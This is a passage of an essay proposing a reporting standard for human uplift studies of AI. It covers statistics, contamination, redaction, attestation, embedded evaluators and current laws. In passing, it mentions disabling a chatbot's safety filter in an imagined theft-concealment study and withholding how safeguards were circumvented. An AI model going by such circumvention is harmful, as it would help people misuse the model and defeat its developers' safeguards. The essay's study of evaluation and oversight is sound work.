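Persuasion is a harder case because it can involve two sets of participants. Suppose the choir wants to know whether a chatbot helps its members write letters asking for donations. Sixty members write with the chatbot and 60 without it, and 1,200 people each read one letter and decide how much to give. Chance decides which members get the chatbot, but the team measures the outcome in the readers. A report that described only the members would leave out the people whose minds they were trying to change. (If the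 chatbot wrote the letters by itself, the experiment would measure the chatbot's own powers of persuasion and would not be an uplift study.)

All seven items still apply to both kinds of study, since each has a question, an AI system, a comparison, a group of people, a task, some arrangement for training and payment, and an outcome. But the details that readers need under each item differ. This is a reason to have a common core with short additions for each field. The test for inclusion can decide which details go in the core, because readers in every field need them, and which go in an addition, because only readers in one field do.

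Other standards already combine a general core with additions for particular kinds of study. CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial. Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for describing how researchers tested a model, as a small addition to whichever standard covers the rest of the study. *Principles and Guidelines* presents its 33 guidelines as suitable for any field, but lists field-specific versions as future work.

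The additions might look like this:

| Core item | Biology | Coding | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control condition | Whether people could ask an expert for help | Which autocomplete and other coding tools stayed on | Whether a person, a leaflet or nothing took the AI's place |
| Participants | Hands-on laboratory experience | Experience with the programming language and with this program | The audience, as well as the people trying to persuade it |
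| Task | Laboratory work or a written plan, any harmless substitutes, and whether people shared equipment | Who chose the tasks, and whether both groups worked on the same program | The topic, and what the audience thought about it beforehand |
| Outcome | Which steps counted if people finished only part of the work | Whether the code worked, as well as how long it took | When the team measured opinions or donations, and whether the change lasted |

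The biology column largely follows STREAM's appendix and the laboratory study. The coding column draws on software engineers' existing standards and on the problems METR had with its experiment on programmers. The persuasion column has the least support, and researchers in that field should revise it before anyone relies on it.

The list of additions also has to stay short if people are going to use it. TRIPOD-LLM, a standard for medical studies that use language models, has 19 main items and 50 subitems, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. A company preparing a model report is more likely to complete seven items and four additions than a list of that length.

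## What a minimum standard must say about conduct, analysis and conclusions

The first seven items cover what the team meant to compare. Eight more cover what happened once the participants arrived, along with the analysis and the conclusions. Most of these eight take a few sentences in a finished report.

### Item 8: registration and deviations

> The report must state where and when the team registered its plan, or that the team did not register one. It must list every departure from the plan, with the date, the reason and whether anyone involved in the change had seen results by group.

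*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that registration improves credibility only if researchers follow the plan or explain where they didn't. What the team knew when it changed the plan often matters more than the size of the change. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered their pass mark after their last session, which would be much more worrying if the analysts had already known who had used AI.

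A team can still register a plan that is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues, in their standard for benchmarks, accept a plan that the developer has instead shared in advance with a credible third party.

*We preregistered the study* leaves out everything a reader would want to check. The choir team could write:

*We registered our plan on 2 March, before the first session. On 11 March a burst pipe closed the library, and we moved nine people's sessions to a college. We thought of the comparison by age only after seeing the results.*

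### Item 9: random assignment

A minimum standard must require researchers to state whether they randomly assigned individuals, teams or whole classes, and what proportion they assigned to each condition. They must also state how they generated the random order and who could see it before each person joined.

People who work side by side share tips, so a team may prefer to give the chatbot to whole classes. That choice reduces the amount of information in the sample. If *m* is the size of each class and *r* measures how alike classmates' results are (from 0 to 1), the sample is worth its actual size divided by

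1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With 120 people in classes of ten and a modest *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the study is only as informative as one with 63 people who weren't grouped into classes. A reader who didn't know about the classes would trust the result too much.

Hong and colleagues took more precautions with randomization than most teams would need. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a program that drew on the Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers from the US standards agency NIST. The team had registered in advance the times from which it would take the numbers, so nobody could rerun the assignment until it produced groups they preferred. The statistician then loaded the list of assignments into a database that hid it from the staff.

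For the choir, two sentences would replace *participants were randomly assigned*:

*After all 120 people had taken the arithmetic test, a colleague with no other part in the study ran a program that picked 60 of them for the chatbot group. The staff running the sessions learned each person's group only on the day.*

### Item 10: participant numbers at each stage

The report must state how many people applied, how many the team turned away and how many declined. After assignment, it must state how many people in each group started, left early and entered the analysis, with the reasons.

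A team can report the number of participants at each stage in a CONSORT flow diagram. The recruitment numbers deserve more attention than in a drug trial, because people who dislike working without AI may refuse to join, as METR found with its programmers.

"Completed" also needs a definition. For their analysis of people who had followed the protocol, Hong and colleagues required attendance at 35 of the 39 sessions or success in all five tasks before the end. The second criterion is reasonable because someone who has finished every task has no reason to stay, but it makes inclusion depend partly on success. That is another reason to put the analysis of all participants first, as they did.

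*Some participants did not finish* could hide almost anything. The choir team's version gives readers enough to redo the sum:

*Of 134 applicants, we turned away 14 who had worked as bookkeepers. We assigned 60 people to each group. Two in the chatbot group and five in the control group left early, and their unfinished accounts count as failures.*

In this case, leaving those seven people out would have raised the pass rates only slightly, from 25% and 10% to 26% and 11%.

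### Item 11: contamination and how the team looked for it

Researchers should report what they did to keep AI away from the control group, how they checked, and how many breaches they found. They should also report how many people in the treatment group barely used the AI.

A statement that a study found no violations is worth little if nobody checked for them. Paskov and colleagues collected several ways to check, including monitored laptops and an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Checks matter more in studies that pay bonuses, because bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat.

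Where a study takes place also matters. Hong and colleagues controlled the devices in their laboratory, but participants went home every evening for eight weeks. The team banned homework but could not check whether anyone did it. The four control participants who admitted to using AI said they had done so in at most a quarter of the sessions.

The opposite problem, people in the AI group barely using AI, was probably larger. Some used almost none, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The paper's rule for "engagement" would not have identified the light users, because a single web search or training event satisfied it. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a much stricter definition as an example: use of the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. A report has to state which kind of rule the study applied.

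### How rule-breaking shrinks an effect

Suppose the choir team repeats its study with 100 people in each group and supervises them badly. Only 80 people in the chatbot group use the chatbot, and 20 in the control group use it secretly. The chance of passing is 25% for anyone who uses it and 10% for anyone who doesn't.

| Group | Passes among chatbot users | Passes among the rest | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
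| Chatbot group | 20 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 22 of 100 |
| Control group | 5 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 13 of 100 |

Using the chatbot raises the chance of passing by 15 points, but the intention-to-treat analysis finds a gain of 9. The ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.7. In general,

measured effect = (share using AI in the treatment group − share using it in the control group) × effect of using it

which here is (0.8 − 0.2) × 15 = 9. A smaller effect is also harder to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it, the team would need about 280 people in each group instead of 100.

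Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested removing participants who break the rules. Removing the 20 secret users leaves 8 passes among 80 people in the control group, and the estimated gain becomes 12 points, which is still wrong. In a real study, the estimate could easily be too high, because cheaters may be the most determined participants, and the control group would lose them while the chatbot group kept its most determined members.

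A better correction is to divide the measured effect by the difference in use: 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15. Statisticians call the result the complier-average causal effect, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends it as a check beside the intention-to-treat analysis. The correction relies on several assumptions:

- Chance decided the groups, and being in the chatbot group made people more likely to use the chatbot.
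- The assignment affected results only through use of the chatbot. This fails if people in the control group gave up because they felt short-changed.
- Nobody was contrary enough to use the chatbot only if told not to.
- One person's use of the chatbot didn't help or hinder anybody else.
- The team measured use correctly, and "use" meant much the same thing in both groups. One furtive question on a phone is not three hours with the chatbot.

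Even if all of these hold, the 15 points apply only to the 60% of people who used the chatbot when given it and would have gone without it otherwise. They apply to everyone only if the chatbot helps everyone equally, as this example assumes.

The measurement of use is the most likely to go wrong. If only 10 of the 20 secret users admit it, the team will divide by 0.7 and report about 13 points. Dividing also widens the confidence interval, so the corrected figure looks more precise than it is when printed alone. A report should therefore give the uncorrected result first and state the shares used for any correction.

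Which figure matters more depends on the decision. The 9-point figure measures what happens when people get access to the chatbot and use it as much or as little as they like. Someone worried about a person who is sure to use the chatbot needs an estimate of the effect of using it.

### Item 12: blinding and the graders' agreement

The report must state which participants, staff, graders and analysts knew who was in each group. It must also explain how the team hid group assignments from the graders and give a measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance.

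Participants always know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues note that a measured effect may therefore reflect people's expectations of AI as well as its actual help. Researchers can't remove this problem through reporting, but they can acknowledge it and show that the graders, at least, didn't know which participants had used a chatbot.

Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups before assessing them in batches, so that the order did not reveal which group a sample came from. Blinding graders is harder with written work, because they may recognise a chatbot's prose. Researchers can ask graders to guess each writer's group, then report how often the guesses were right.

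Item 7 already requires researchers to report how closely the graders agreed, but the plain percentage can flatter them. The two bookkeepers agreed on 117 of the 120 sets of accounts, or 97.5%. Only 21 sets passed, though, so a bookkeeper who failed every set unread would still have agreed with a careful colleague on the other 99. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, compares the agreement with what two people would reach by handing out passes at random at the same rate. Here that is about 71%:

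kappa = (0.975 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711) = 0.91

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The bookkeeper who failed everyone would score 0.

*Independent experts graded the work blind* doesn't say blind to what. The choir team could write:

*Participants and session staff knew the groups. The two bookkeepers did not: we removed names and chat links from the accounts and shuffled them. Their kappa was 0.91. The analyst saw the groups only after the marks were final.*

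### Item 13: the reason for the sample size

A minimum standard should require researchers to explain why they recruited the number of people they did, and how large an effect the study could detect with that number. They should give the assumed success rates, the statistical power and the significance threshold. Being able to afford only 120 people is an acceptable reason. McCaslin and colleagues recognise that cost often limits these studies, and ask only that the report be clear about what the study has the power to show.

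Readers can check the assumptions that a study states. Hong and colleagues, for example, report the single-task figures behind their planned success rates of 18.8% for the control group and 40.4% for the AI group. Combining those figures by hand gives the same 18.8% for the control group but 39.4% for the AI group, a difference that may come from their simulations. At 39.4%, they would have needed about 81 people per group instead of 75, but this matters little compared with how far both groups fell short of the plan.

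How many people would a new study need, now that the control group's rate is known to be around 6.6%? Suppose AI doubles it to 13.2%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting that. The usual approximation for the number in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold (1.96 for a two-sided test at 0.05, 2.81 at 0.005) and *z*₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). At a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 320.

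| Threshold | People per group, one-sided test | People per group, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 250 | 320 |
| 0.005 | 470 | 540 |

The exact test that Hong and colleagues used would need about 30 more participants in each group. Their groups had 76 and 77. They later estimated that the study had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

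The choir team's statement can be short:

*We recruited as many people as our budget allowed. With 60 in each group, a two-sided test at 0.05 would detect a rise from 10% to 25% about six times in ten.*

### Should the threshold be 0.005?

Meeting the threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* proposes for new claims about AI's effects requires the larger numbers in that table. The framework takes the threshold from a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues, and argues that early studies set precedents and that researchers in a new field have many chances to find a false positive, especially because they can vary so much about the AI and the analysis.

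For safety studies, though, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. It can put a dangerous product in millions of hands, while a false alarm can lead a company to add unneeded safeguards or delay a product. With 320 people per group, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the chance of detecting a doubling from 80% to about 50%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often AI really has such effects. Suppose that, across 100 studies of that size, AI doubles success in 20 and has no effect in the other 80.

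| Threshold | Real doublings missed | False findings of a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.2 |

The stricter threshold misses six more real effects and avoids about 1.8 false alarms, so it pays only if a false alarm costs over three times as much as a miss. That is hard to believe of a study about weapons. But if the effect is real in only 5 of the 100 cases, the stricter threshold misses about 1.5 more effects and avoids 2.1 false alarms. It is then the better choice even if a false alarm does slightly less damage than a miss. (The 80% and 50% apply only to a doubling. Both thresholds would miss smaller effects more often.)

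There are some good replies to criticism of the framework. Under it, researchers treat the p-value as a continuous measure and call results "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong", so a p-value of 0.03 still counts as some evidence. A team can maintain statistical power by recruiting more participants. A company can also act before it has proof, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

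The advice to recruit more people is the weakest of these. Repeating the eight-week laboratory study at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $2 million in pay with 320 people per group, and about $3.4 million with 540. The framework allows a less strict threshold for registered studies with over 1,000 people per group, but this is of little help to a laboratory team. Press releases are also likely to drop the label "suggestive", and tend to report a result that missed its threshold as "no significant uplift".

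The case for a significance threshold of 0.005 is stronger for claims that AI makes people more productive, because a false positive may spread widely and waiting for another study does little harm. For dangerous tasks, missing a real effect is the worse error, and a single strict threshold makes that error more likely. A minimum standard can let each team choose its threshold and require it to report the threshold, the date it was chosen, the reasons for it and the exact p-value.

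### Item 14: results for each group, with both kinds of effect

The report must give the number of successes and the number of people in each group. It must also give the absolute and relative effects, each with a confidence interval, and identify the method and analysis used to produce each interval.

For outcomes on a scale, such as marks out of ten, each group's average, spread and number of people take the place of the counts. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies should estimate the size of an effect instead of relying only on tests of its direction. Readers can estimate the size from these figures even if the research team hasn't.

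Readers can work out the counts behind Hong and colleagues' main result from the percentages and group sizes, because 5.2% of the 77 people with AI can only be 4 people, and 6.6% of the 76 without it can only be 5.

The difference is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one such study to another, is

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

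Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives an interval from −8.8 to 6.1 points. This method is only approximate when successes are so few. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better, gives −9.9 to 6.9 points.

For the ratio, 0.79, the calculation uses logarithms. The standard error of the log ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by *e*^(1.96 × 0.65), which is about 3.6, gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and got 0.24 to 2.62.

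The study's data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the p-value of 0.759 does not show that AI made no difference. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.18 and AI would have appeared to help slightly.

The two intervals seem inconsistent about the largest plausible benefit, since adding 7 points to 6.6% only about doubles it. They differ because the control group's true rate is also uncertain. If that rate was 4%, an extra 6 points would make people two and a half times as likely to succeed. This is one reason readers need both measures.

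The last requirement, to identify each interval, matters because 2.62 is the upper limit of two different intervals in this paper, one for the registered primary outcome and one for the unplanned estimate for a typical task. Someone who remembers only "at most 2.6 times" could easily mistake the unplanned estimate for the result of the planned test.

*The chatbot group performed significantly better* meets none of this item. One line is enough for the choir:

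*Fifteen of 60 people passed with the chatbot and 6 of 60 without it: a gain of 15 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 28) and a ratio of 2.5 (just above 1 to 6), by intention to treat; p = 0.03.*

### Item 15: the claim, its scope and what the study could not detect

The report should state its main conclusion in one sentence that includes the participants, the AI, the comparison, the time and the uncertainty. It should also name the conclusions that readers might draw but the study doesn't support, and state the smallest effect the study had a good chance of detecting.

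*Principles and Guidelines* provides the template for the sentence, and also warns that a large p-value does not show that an effect is absent. *AI did not help novices in the laboratory* ignores the warning. A conclusion that fits the figures from Hong and colleagues would be longer:

*Among people with little laboratory experience, 5.2% completed three core tasks with mid-2025 AI models and 6.6% with the internet alone, over eight weeks. The study was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate (ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).*

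To show that AI makes no important difference, a team can decide beforehand how large a gain would matter and draw that conclusion only if the whole confidence interval lies below that gain. The equivalence tests that the framework suggests for small or absent effects use this idea. If a doubling is the gain that matters, the laboratory study does not support the conclusion, because the upper limit of its confidence interval is 2.62.

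If AI truly had no effect and 6.6% of both groups succeeded, a study would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing, which requires an upper limit below 2. That is six times the size of the actual study. Most teams can't afford a study that large. They can still publish a useful result, but not under the heading "no uplift".

The stated limits on a study's scope should include time. McCaslin and colleagues' standard for benchmarks requires developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the model openly. An uplift study can't measure future performance, but its report should at least warn readers not to assume that the results will still hold later. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", because models, tools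 and users' skills will all change.

The choir team's limits fit in a few lines:

*The result applies to this version of the chatbot and to people with three hours and a complete folder. It does not show that the chatbot can turn a novice into a competent treasurer. We had little chance of detecting a gain of 5 points.*

### Description instead of testing

Items 13 to 15 assume that an uplift study should estimate an effect and its uncertainty. The strongest dissent comes from *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a December 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. The paper, which is also the source of the objection to a primary outcome under item 7, calls for replacing formal tests with a rich description of what people did.

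The team recruited ten of the laboratory's employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless materials, and those who failed could try again. An expert helped anyone who got stuck.

According to the paper, a single test would mean little because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is so hard to define. Regulators and designers would learn more from a record of where people went wrong and how the AI contributed. In early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers using o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down.

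A comparison of pass rates would have missed these valuable observations. They need no statistics, because one volunteer hunting for a red button is enough to show that the problem exists. The later reanalysis of the eight-week laboratory study likewise used conversations and notebooks to find what the success rates could not show.

The paper's argument based on differences between people is much less convincing. Those differences are the reason studies use random assignment and confidence intervals, which measure how far the differences could skew the results, and ten people differ just as much when a study drops these methods.

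On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished and one of the five without it did, which the paper calls consistent with uplift. The result is also consistent with no uplift, because if ChatGPT had no effect and the same four people were always going to finish, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about one time in four. The paper does state that the study lacked the power for a significant result, but an interval or a calculation like this one would have shown readers how uncertain a result from ten people is.

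For reporting purposes, its best feature is a table of every participant's results. According to the text, one person in the control group succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, yet the total is given as three out of five. The table shows that two more people finished, not one, and that one finisher in each group failed the final chemical check. The methods section had defined success as passing that check. By that definition, three of five participants succeeded with ChatGPT and two of five without it.

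The paper uses a rule of thumb to choose a sample size instead of a power calculation. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after each failure, the treatment group should have about 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 people, so as to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing even one such success, so the rule amounts to a power calculation with rather low power. A 95% chance would take 299 people.

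One report can combine the two approaches. A descriptive study can state under item 13 that the team recruited as many people as it could watch closely, give every participant's result under item 14, and make no claim under item 15 about how much AI helps on average. A large trial can include the kind of observation Los Alamos recommends. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for this, with screen recordings, chat logs and interviews to explain the numbers.

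One of the Los Alamos recommendations makes careful disclosure more important. The paper argues that hardly anyone in the control group should be able to finish the task, because otherwise there is no room for AI to help. If a task is too easy, the paper suggests adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples, that people without AI would struggle to diagnose. A team that follows this advice chooses the difficulty partly because it expects AI to help, and readers need to know that before applying the result to an unadjusted task.

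## How to report sensitive details, and who could enforce a standard

The choir team has no sensitive details to withhold, but researchers who study a dangerous task may have to leave out some of the information covered by the first fifteen items. Readers then need to know what was left out and whether anyone independent has seen it.

### Item 16: omissions and outside readers

> The report must list what the team left out and the reason for each omission. It must name anyone outside the developer who saw the omitted material and print their own statement about it. If nobody outside the developer saw it, the report must state that.

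A paper that says only "We omitted some details for safety reasons" doesn't meet this item, because a reader can't tell whether the team left out a recipe or the number of participants. Researchers should also list danger and commercial secrecy as separate reasons for withholding details, since a reader may accept one and not the other.

Most details are easy to sort by asking whether they would help someone carry out the dangerous task or, like the sample size, only help a reader judge the study.

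| Items | Almost always publishable | May need redaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: question | The decision, the threshold and its date | The exact attack the team had in mind |
| 2: AI system | Version, dates, settings, which safeguards were on | How the team got round the safeguards |
| 3, 4, 6: control condition, participants, training and pay | What the control group could use, people's experience, what the team paid them | Participants' names, the content of any lessons on the subject |
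| 5: task | Time allowed, the kind of work, what the task leaves out | Instructions and materials |
| 7: outcome and scoring | The primary outcome in general terms, who marked the work | The full marking scheme and any successful outputs |
| 8: registration | Where and when, and every later change | The parts of the plan that describe the task |
| 9–15: assignment, numbers, results, claim | All counts, effects and intervals for the main result | Conversations with the AI, and results for single steps if they show where AI helps most |

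The AI version is occasionally an exception, as it may have been for RAND. Any danger in naming a model fades once the model is out of use, so a team that withholds the name should also give a date when it will reconsider.

A team can often black out part of a document instead of withholding all of it. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test question. They black out the dangerous names and methods, but a reader can still see what kind of answer the question calls for, roughly how long the missing passages were, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test.

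### Outside readers, advisory boards and tiers

For everything else, STREAM offers attestation, a statement from an independent party that has seen the missing details. The developer leaves those details out of the model report, gives them to a body such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. The developer then loses no marks on STREAM for the omission. McCaslin and colleagues expect attestations to be useful for methods of defeating safeguards, and for evidence that testers tried hard enough to get a model's best performance.

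They also let developers use an attestation whenever they reasonably believe publication would be against the public interest. This is practical, but it leaves developers to decide what counts as sensitive.

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed giving part of that decision to an advisory board of scientists and subject specialists. The board might include national security advisers for a study of bioterrorism, or doctors for a study of medical work. Unlike an attester, who comments on what the developer has already withheld, a board can object beforehand that the developer is withholding too much. The board's independence depends on its members, and two members of the eight-week laboratory study's board represented funders.

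Paskov and colleagues also report that interviewees saw documentation as a matter of "granularity and audience" rather than a choice between openness and secrecy. This leads to tiered disclosure, in which the public gets one version of the report and vetted readers get a fuller one. The proposal doesn't settle who would vet the readers, and if the developer does it, its critics may never see the fuller version.

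### One report in two versions

Suppose the federation of choirs has a less innocent question: would the chatbot help a dishonest treasurer to hide a theft? The team gives 120 new volunteers a folder from which $900 has gone missing and asks them to write accounts that conceal the loss. An auditor then spends 20 minutes on each set. (This study is as imaginary as the first one, and so is the Guild of Club Auditors.)

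| | Public version | Restricted version adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Version 4.2, used from 4 to 29 May with the safety filter off | How the team turned the filter off |
| Control group | Internet search, with AI answers blocked | Nothing |
| Task | Three hours to write accounts that hide a missing $900 | The folder |
| Participants | 120 adults who had never kept books for pay, 60 in each group by chance | Nothing |
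| Success | The auditor finds nothing wrong | The auditor's checklist |
| Result | 21 of 60 with the chatbot, 9 of 60 without it: 20 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 35), ratio 2.3 (1.2 to 4.7) | The 30 successful sets of accounts, and the results for each way of hiding the money |
| Conversations | The number the team kept (60) | All 60 in full |

Under item 16, the public version would read:

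*We left out the way we turned off the filter, the folder, the checklist, the successful accounts, the results for each method and the conversations, because they could help people hide a theft. We left out nothing for commercial reasons. The Guild of Club Auditors received the full report on 8 June. Its statement follows, unedited.*

*Two of us spent four days on the full report. The public version describes the task fairly. We marked 40 sets of accounts without knowing the groups and agreed with the team on 38. We also recalculated the main result from the raw data. We did not watch the sessions, so we can't confirm that the control group went without AI. The federation paid us $3,000, a fee we agreed before we began.*

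The public version has all the numbers a reader needs to check the main result. Readers have to trust the Guild on whether the task was realistic, but they know how much work the Guild did and what it couldn't check.

### What an attestation proves

An attestation can be true and still establish very little. How much it establishes depends on what the attester saw.

| What the attester saw | What the statement can establish |
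|---|---|
| The material left out of the public version | That the public version describes it fairly |
| The participants' work and the raw data | That the marks and the calculations are right |
| The sessions, or full records of them | That people did what the report describes |
| Every study the developer ran on the question | That the developer didn't pick the most reassuring one |

STREAM requires the developer to share the specific information it omitted, which corresponds to the first row. A developer would find the last row easiest to neglect. Suppose a model is dangerous and each study has 60% power, so each has a 40% chance of missing the danger. A company that runs three such studies will get at least one reassuring result in 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of cases. If it hands over only that study, the attester can honestly confirm everything in the report. Registering each study with the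 attester before it begins would prevent this.

Attesters should also word their statements themselves. In one of STREAM's model texts, the developer writes that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods in detail and confirmed its risk category. A reader can't tell from this whether the experts had reservations.

An attestation is weaker when the attester depends on the developer. The attester may want more work from the developer, need its permission to publish, or see only what the developer chooses to show. If the developer can block unfavourable statements, favourable ones are less credible too, because readers don't know how many it blocked. A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's cooperation unless it has a legal right of access.

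### Evaluators inside the companies

Recent commitments by AI companies test how much independence developers will allow evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary, with no government regulation for now.

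Anthropic has since given six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company can't block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR is allowed to tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

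These are good terms, but they apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio specializes in biological risk, so it is the evaluator best placed to vouch for a biological uplift study. But it is on the lowest level, where it has the weakest right to disagree with a study in public because it needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. This last rule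 could be added to Item 16.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because Altman promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI is offering only some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. The first assessments examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work during training and internal use, not how much uplift models provide.

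Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. This condition seems to conflict with paying Accenture, unless it covers only some evaluators.

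Evaluators also rely on staff who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a whole AI company. The objection is weaker for uplift studies, since two people could check one study properly in a week or two, but stronger if the evaluators have to find out whether the company ran other studies it didn't mention.

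### What current laws require

Laws now require some reporting of safety evaluations, but the American ones ask for much less than the sixteen items.

The first such law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

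The reporting rules don't mention uplift studies. A developer could probably satisfy them by stating that it ran a trial in which people with its model scored higher, without giving the size of either group.

The rule on redactions is about half of item 16. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But they don't have to show the removed parts to anyone outside the company. The rule applies only to redactions, so a company that never included the group sizes in its summary doesn't have to explain the omission.

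The definition of catastrophic risk is closer to the idea of uplift because it excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere. A control group with ordinary internet access tests something similar, although the law doesn't require one.

New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move from asking companies to document their safety work to making them show that it operates as intended.

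The engrossed text of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor signed it, sets conditions that would suit an attester well:

- The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.
- The auditor's report must describe what information the auditor reviewed.
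- The developer must publish that report, with suitable redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. A bigger limitation is that the auditor checks compliance with the law, which requires only summaries. An uplift report could omit every dropout and still pass the audit. According to Carahsoft, the law's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those amounts are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

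The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists human uplift studies as an example of an evaluation method. Signatories send a full model report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore receive a good description of an uplift study that is never published.

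| Rule | What the public gets | Does it name uplift studies? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the model report, where necessary | Yes, as one possible method | Published July 2025; the AI Act's duties began that August, and enforcement a year later |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Not in its reporting rules | From 1 January 2026 |
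| New York, RAISE Act | Reports on much the same template as California's | Not part of that template | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar summaries, plus a redacted audit report | Not in its reporting rules | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### How a voluntary standard could become binding

SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which could matter more for uplift studies than the law's rules on summaries. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If an agreed reporting standard for uplift studies existed, a developer that promised in its framework to follow it would break the law by ignoring it. The Illinois bill has the same provision, and an auditor there would have to check whether the developer kept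 its promise.

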